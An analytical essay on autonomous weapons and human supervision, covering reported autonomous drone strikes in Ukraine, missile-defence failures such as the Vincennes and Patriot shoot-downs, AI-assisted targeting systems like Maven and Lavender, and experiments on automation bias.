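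On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, had described a single test two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises it as a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Internetua's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), the quadcopters flew to the front line on a programmed route and then switched on an AI mode called "Terminator", which was meant to find and attack any target there. Pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* says the test also destroyed a lorry.

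Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as a report that still needs confirmation. That caution seems right, because the account comes from Kokhanovskyi, the head of a company that makes drones, and surfaced two years after the event. Inspection flights found bodies, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers in the area, so the test drones may not have caused those deaths. However, Kokhanovskyi claimed a modest result from a single test, and someone inventing a sales pitch might have claimed more.

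Even if every detail is true, the test is weak evidence of accuracy. If a drone may attack anything in an area, its software hardly has to distinguish between targets, and the result depends almost entirely on who is there. Internetua notes that the drones could hit friendly troops or civilians, and that nobody knows how well they chose targets compared with pilots. The two dead soldiers and the lorry are the successes, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many drones flew and what the others hit.

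The test is also hard to reconcile with what CSIS was told in 2025, that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield. But most of the people Bondar interviewed could easily not have known about a one-off experiment. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Internetua said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

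By 2026 the evidence was stronger on the Russian side. In April, Bondar (2026) concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found an onboard computer powerful enough to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The drones also flew in groups where jamming blocked their signals, apparently using painted markings to recognise each other, and seemed to select targets independently. Bondar's sources included interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and more than 150 Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. "Likely" is appropriate because people watching from the ground have to infer how a drone selected its target.

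On 3 July the Ukrainian specialist known as Flash warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya, a small winged drone, on a large scale in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026). Three days later a Molniya killed three people near a petrol station in the city: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. Experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia had caused without a person in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

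Investigators think the operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was supposed to find one and steer the drone into it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists the findings that led Ukrainian officials and experts to this conclusion. Some of these findings are stronger evidence of autonomous target selection than others.

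| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them or choosing targets during the flight | They could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | They had enough computing power to recognise objects | The same computer can also handle navigation |
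| The computer held images of the terrain | They could find their way without satellite signals | This concerns the route, not the choice of target |
| The code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | The drones were meant to select targets | Whether the software selected one on 6 July, and how reliably it works |

The code is the most important finding because many of the other findings could also fit an older type of weapon. Molfar points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground below with stored images in the 1980s. Such a missile also needs no operator in flight, but people choose its target before launch.

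Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian crimes. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computers were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But anyone can buy that hardware from a reseller, and identifying it does not establish what the software did.

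The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to steer around a building near the petrol station and exploded. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the deaths to debris from the crash. By all three accounts, the three people died because the drone flew into something, not because its software mistook them or a building for a propane tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, though a pilot with a working video link might have seen it in time. The attack shows that autonomous weapons can kill civilians through poor flying as well as poor recognition, but it provides no evidence about recognition errors.

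If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, possibly killing more people. The software's makers would count that as a correct match. Striking the tank would have been lawful only if the station was serving the Ukrainian military and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. Better recognition would not have helped the people at the station, because the Russians who planned the attack had chosen to send a drone there.

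How much the software chose is also debatable. The operators picked the petrol station and the software only had to pick an object within it, which gave it less freedom than a drone searching a valley for any battle tank. If the planners had identified the propane tanks at that station in advance, the tanks might count as a "specific target group" under the US directive, and the drone as semi-autonomous. If they knew only that petrol stations usually have propane tanks, the software selected the target. The published findings do not show which was the case.

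Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider. In April, Bondar had written that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims survived, or if nobody had documented their deaths as thoroughly. Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those drones' attacks.

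### What data would settle the question

Armies already have much of what they need to measure recognition errors. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large collection of labelled battlefield images for training models, and keeps a separate test set that includes vehicles in unusual colours, under camouflage or anti-drone nets, and half-hidden in bushes. CSIS says the test set is meant to assess false positives accurately, but its study gives no results. The study does report 1.6% false positives for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. Developers can evidently measure this kind of error, though a false alarm from Zvook may only cause someone to switch on a radar.

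A useful trial of a drone that searches for targets would record every vehicle and person in the search area, not just those it attacked. A second drone could film the area, and people independent of the manufacturer could label the footage. The testers would then compare those labels with everything the software flagged at the threshold the army uses. They would need to report how many civilian vehicles the software misclassified, not only the share of its matches that were correct, because that share changes with the number of civilians around. They should report results for trenches, villages and towns separately, or thousands of easy cases at the front could hide a poor record in a town. They should also separate results for people from those for vehicles, since telling a soldier from a farmer in a green jacket is a different problem from recognising a tank.

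The army could test the software by running it without firing while pilots classify the same footage under the same time pressure. Proving that the error rate is very low would take thousands of varied examples, but Ukraine's drones presumably film far more vehicles than that. This test would miss some failures that matter in a real attack, including collisions like the one in Zaporizhzhia, so the army would also need flight tests with dummy warheads.

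Ukraine may also be able to estimate an error rate for Russia's drones. The Molniyas arrived in waves, some failed to explode, and investigators say they could read the list of target types in the code. If they recorded where each drone came down and compared the impact sites with that list, they could estimate how often the drones hit a listed type of target. The estimate would be rough, because the crash site of a drone that was shot down or hit a wall doesn't show which target the software had finally selected, but it would be better than anything now public.

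Armies have a legitimate reason to keep detailed results secret, because an enemy who knew which conditions confuse the software could exploit them. But they could publish the share of civilian vehicles the software misclassified in each type of terrain without revealing which disguises work, or let a trusted outside body check the full results. If the software made fewer of these errors than pilots in villages and towns, while finding as many real targets, that would be the first solid evidence for the humanitarian case for autonomy.

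## Can people supervise a missile defence that must fire within seconds?

Much more is publicly known about the mistakes of automated missile defences than about those of attack drones. Official inquiries examined four failures between 1988 and 2003 in detail. These cases suggest that people control such a weapon mainly through what they decide beforehand, such as when it may fire and at what. In the last seconds, a crew can stop some mistakes but mostly has to trust its screens and its colleagues.

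### From radar echo to launch

Most automated defences work in roughly the same way:

1. **Track.** A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. A computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction.
2. **Classify.** The computer compares the track with stored descriptions of missiles and aircraft. It also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Silence does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because transponders can fail.
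3. **Predict the impact point.** Rockets and ballistic missiles follow a fairly predictable curve, so the computer can estimate where they will land. Israel designed its Iron Dome system to ignore rockets heading for open ground. In the 2003 Iraq war, American-led forces left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.
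4. **Rank the threats.** The computer works out which objects will arrive first, what they would hit, and which of them an interceptor can still reach.
5. **Fire.** The system assigns a weapon to the target, launches it, and keeps tracking to see whether it needs to fire again.

How much control the crew has depends on the system and its setting. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, lets the crew enter rules in advance about a target's speed, height, direction and replies to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Some rules only trigger an alarm, while others can trigger a missile launch. The US Army first designed Patriot, a ground-based system, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles.

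| System and setting | What starts an attack | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, automatic | The gun's computer | Block firing with a "hold fire" control |
| Aegis, manual or semi-automatic | A crew member's order | Check the track and decide not to fire |
| Aegis, automatic | A track that meets the crew's rules | Change the rules or hold fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator's approval | Refuse approval, or abort the missile in flight |
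| Patriot, automatic | The computer | Halt the attack, or abort the missile in flight |

Public accounts of Iron Dome generally describe a soldier who has a few seconds to approve a launch the computer recommends, but Israel does not publish the system's full range of settings.

### How many seconds does a crew have?

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or 27.6, kilometres away. This is a little further than the straight-line distance to the horizon would allow, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile will hit the ship 92 seconds after it appears, and at 900 metres per second it will take 31 seconds.

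The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose also that the computer needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, that the ship's interceptors average 800 metres per second, and that the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so that the close-in gun has a chance to hit it if the interceptor misses. These three figures are invented to show how quickly the time runs out.

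| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| From the horizon to the 5 km line | 75 s | 25 s |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 69 s | 19 s |
| After subtracting tracking and classification | 59 s | 9 s |
| If the crew also wants 3 seconds to check the result and time for a second shot | 46 s | None |

In nine seconds, the crew could press a button but could not ask a nearby airport whether a flight had left late. They would have time for a second shot at the faster missile only if the ship launched its first interceptor about a second before the missile came over the horizon. They would therefore have to fire two interceptors together, without waiting to see whether one was enough. If several missiles arrived at once, the crew would have even less time for each.

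An aircraft with its own radar could detect the missile sooner and give the crew more time. Slower weapons also leave more time. A propeller drone flying just as low at 50 metres per second would take more than nine minutes to cover the same distance, so the case for automatic fire is much weaker against a single slow drone than against a fast missile.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft accurately. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its air corridor, and its transponder was sending a civilian code.

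The crew, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had left 27 minutes late from an airfield that military jets also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. An operator also once picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. That signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to place an electronic window over an aircraft by hand to query it, and the window had stayed over the airfield after the airliner flew on.

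Less than half a minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that crew member's own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he expected from a fighter. When the aircraft was about nine nautical miles away, he decided he could wait no longer and turned the firing key.

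The fatal errors were therefore mostly human, though the equipment made them easier to make. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, and the identification window did not follow the aircraft automatically. A more automated ship would have had the correct altitude, but it might still have fired if its rules treated an approaching aircraft with no military IFF reply as hostile. The published report deletes the section on the rules the crew had entered.

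Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the false report of a descent. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because a hostile aircraft could also have attacked from the airliner's true height. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would probably not have saved the airliner, and the ship needed a better way to identify it.

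The inquiry also shows that a captain may be able to use little of the available time. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four of them, but the speedboats and a jammed gun took up most of his attention. Crist estimated that the captain had less than a minute to decide.

Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the crew member to see what the crew already expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reason for its expectation, since American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

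### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Once a Patriot radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The battery's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could store only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest and lost about 0.0000000954 seconds at every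 tick.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so that tiny loss had grown to an error of 0.343 seconds (3,600,000 × 0.0000000954). GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed given elsewhere in GAO's report, the gate would have moved by about 575 metres, which would still have put it in the wrong place.

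| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m (Patriot starts to lose its targets) |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The Army had known for two weeks about the problem that caused the computer's error that night. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which at that rate would happen after 20 hours. Nobody did the calculation, because officials assumed that crews did not run the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

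At Dhahran the computer never presented the Scud as a target, so a crew member watching the screen could have done little about it. The power to veto a launch helps only when a machine is about to fire at the wrong thing.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these attempts successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

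The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

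A working transponder would have prevented the attack. The Tornado's transponder, which answered encrypted queries, had probably lost power without any warning to the crew. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through another battery and knew little about the wider air traffic. They were also watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal.

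The machine misclassified the aircraft, but the soldiers chose to launch. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they broke no rules. The Ministry of Defence estimated that they had about one minute to decide. It concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. The crew had time to supervise the machine, but had learned that waiting was dangerous. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time of under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

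The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriots shot down on 2 April. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to a summary of the military inquiry, two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers broke launch procedures. The summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified it. The fullest public explanation is in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the two shoot-downs.

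After the loss of the Tornado, some commanders had put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave the crews time to check a target again. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

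The false track was a machine error and the order was a human one, but the controls made the human error easy to make because the same action prepared a launcher and released its missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair and doubted that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

The nine Iraqi missiles flew among about 41,000 coalition flights. American Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. That is roughly one fatal mistake per 20,000 coalition flights. With so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of false alarms produced a large share of mistaken attacks, as with a drone that searches among mostly civilian vehicles.

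### What the Army changed

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shoot-down by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

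The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires at a track, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It does the same job as putting launchers on standby, but lets a crew prepare a launcher without accidentally releasing a missile. It also returns the firing decision to a person, which helps against false tracks but delays firing at real ones.

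The Army also added a layer of oversight to decisions to fire. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach soldiers how to question the computer's classifications. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many of the services' exercises. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews check their transponders with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure.

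Training changed much less than equipment. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. A few years later the Pentagon's head of operational testing said Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army kept moving crew members to other posts before they could acquire it.

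### Why watching is harder than doing

Hawley's main finding is that people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the 2003 shoot-downs, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who control each step of an attack know what is happening, but those who only watch lose track of the situation, notice problems later and need time to work out what the machine is doing before they can correct it. They also get less practice at the skills they will need when the machine fails.

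A long run of correct decisions makes this worse by giving crews a reason to stop checking. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to trust the system's automatic mode, reduced crew training and assigned less experienced soldiers. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever human control the manual requires. On this view, the American requirement for "positive human control" of such defences had little effect, because officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console.

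Hawley traces part of the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly craft would have been there, and a nuclear attack would have justified great risks. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets, and its automatic mode gave crews few ways to influence the computer other than stopping it. *Machine Failing* (2024) also links the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military bought and developed software.

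The soldiers of 2003 had poor training and incomplete information, so their failure does not prove that well-prepared crews would fail too. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier flight-deck crews perform reliably in complicated and dangerous conditions. Hawley cites both as models and thinks longer, harder training would help, but is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. Realistic practice is hard to provide because the emergencies that matter are rare and unusual.

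Hawley does not want a person to approve every shot either. In a large missile attack, a crew that distrusts the system may hold back interceptors until it is too late. More human control would reduce the number of friendly aircraft shot down, but it could let more missiles through. The right balance depends on how many friendly aircraft and incoming missiles there are. It would be different with five friendly aircraft and 50 missiles than with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles.

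### Why missiles are easier to bound than people

The speed that leaves a crew so little time also makes missiles easier to recognise. Almost nothing civilian flies towards a warship 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres per second. Flight 655 was about 4,100 metres up and travelling at roughly 200 metres per second when it was hit. A rule allowing automatic fire only at objects lower than 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second would have excluded the airliner on both height and speed. No similar rule separates a soldier from a farmer, because both walk at the same speed and give off the same heat.

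A missile also can't surrender, so it stays a lawful target until it lands. The defence protects a known place, so its crew can learn the local air routes. A weapon that searches for people has to go where they are, often with no one able to view what its sensors detect.

These advantages disappear if commanders write the rules too broadly. The Tornado was nearly 5,500 metres up and coming in to land, but the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include it. Tighter rules can exclude real threats, since a rule written for missiles that skim the sea would not cover one that dived from above. A sensible compromise would be to allow automatic fire only at the few kinds of object that are both very fast and unmistakable, and to require a person's approval for everything else, so that people make the decisions they have time for.

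Good rules would still not have saved the F/A-18, because a false track can have the same speed and path as a real missile. Requiring a second radar elsewhere to confirm the track might have shown that it was false, if the two radars could share data fast enough. In 2003 they often could not, and the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

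### Testing the supervisors

Patriot's developers assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known classification errors. According to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption before the 2003 war. A test would have to present crews with the kinds of situation that have led to fatal errors: a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, a false track caused by interference, and an airliner that leaves late from a military airfield. These should come without warning after hours of uneventful watching, because a crew that expects a trick will be unusually alert.

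The testers should run the same scenarios with the machine alone, with a crew that can veto its shots, and with a crew that must approve them, and count the friendly aircraft shot down and the real missiles that get through each time. If crews with a veto shot down as many friendly aircraft as the machine did alone, their supervision would be adding nothing. If they shot down fewer but let several more missiles through, commanders would at least know how much missile defence they lose by allowing a veto.

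Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If crews caught all of 60 independent staged errors, testers could be 95% confident that the crews would miss fewer than about one in 20 errors of the same kinds. The crews would also need the same training and experience as wartime crews. Hawley questioned whether the results of the 2006 Patriot test were valid because the soldiers were so poorly prepared.

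Combat records could supply the rest of the evidence. The Vincennes's data tapes let investigators establish that the airliner was climbing when the crew said it was descending. The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the recorded data revealed the clock problem. If armies logged every launch that a crew vetoed, approved or simply allowed, along with what the target turned out to be, they could measure how often supervision prevents a mistake.

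## Is a person who approves a machine's target list in control?

Officers who approve targets from a list rarely face the time pressure of an air defence crew with a missile seconds away, so in principle they can check each target. How much they check in practice depends on how many targets the software proposes and on whether they look at any evidence besides the list. Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that officers have sometimes approved targets with very little checking, though the Israeli and American militaries have published almost nothing about how they review targets.

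### How software builds a target list

The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for possible militant hideouts. From the description by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now works roughly like this:

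1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. Commanders ask for certain types of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and the software ranks them by strategic importance.
3. For each target, the software proposes a unit to attack it, a weapon and a direction of approach.
4. An officer approves the strike on the same screen.
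5. After the attack, the software reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of those 2,000 people presumably caught each other's mistakes, so a smaller staff may mean fewer checks.

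According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but the gap shows why it matters whether an officer looks at the image or only reads the software's label.

Israel has used two targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, "almost automatically" proposes buildings to bomb, according to reporting that The Conversation summarises. Lavender, which lists people, was reportedly trained on the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. Fortune (2024) notes that the training data included some civil defence workers, which could have taught the software to treat rescuers' habits as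 signs of militancy.

### What +972 Magazine alleged about Lavender

The allegations come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publication +972 Magazine. The investigation reported that the system had at one point marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them, even though it knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

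At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At eight minutes each, it would take more than two years.

The 10% presumably means that one in ten people on the list, or 3,700 of 37,000, was not a militant. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians in Gaza, which has about two million people, the list would have been several times longer. Confirming that a target was male would have removed any women from those wrongly listed, but not a man whose phone use or contacts resembled a militant's.

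The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it denied using an AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" and said that its information systems help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. It also maintained that people make the key decisions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, and it has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI. The dispute is over whether Lavender in effect chose the targets, and how carefully people checked them.

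The 20-second claim is the least certain of the main allegations. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and Kahn and colleagues think, based on later Washington Post reporting, that the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold. That would be a form of control, but it would not protect a civilian who scored above the threshold unless somebody also checked that person's case.

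### What investigators have found about the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Senior officials said Maven had helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them.

It is less clear how many targets the software originally proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest. Many targets probably came from lists analysts had compiled before the war.

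One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the coordinates from outdated information, according to the preliminary findings that Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, described in March. Later reports identified several chances to correct the error:

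- **2016:** Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- **2019:** An analyst noted changes at the site, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database.
- **Before the strike:** Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.
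- **At the start of the war:** Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Unnamed sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that they did so for "expediency".

In April, an officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report on the strike, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The role of AI is therefore unsettled. Klare cites a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised, but reports that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the analysts.

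The old database entry is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike, and it would have been dangerous without any AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. But faster software can use more old entries in a day, though it could also help find them. Some targeting experts want entries to be checked automatically against public maps, which might have shown that the building was a school.

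More time might not have been enough to save the school. An officer who spent an hour reading a record that listed the building as a naval facility would probably still have approved the target. The officer also needed a recent image, a public map or the analyst's note, and a commander willing to delay the strike.

Several sources can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but people should still make them. The episode shows that the person deciding may have no way to detect the error.

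### How often do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

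People changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat more likely to distrust it, and those with the most relied on it less blindly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer.

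| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is the better measure of automation bias because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Their training may be the reason, but they also did much better in the practice rounds, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

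Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 45% of the rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds in which the cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include those in which their first answer already matched the AI's, and keeping such an answer is not a sign of distrust.

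Officers who approve target lists may do worse than the participants, who had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer usually sees the software's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. That finding fits Hawley's account of Patriot crews.

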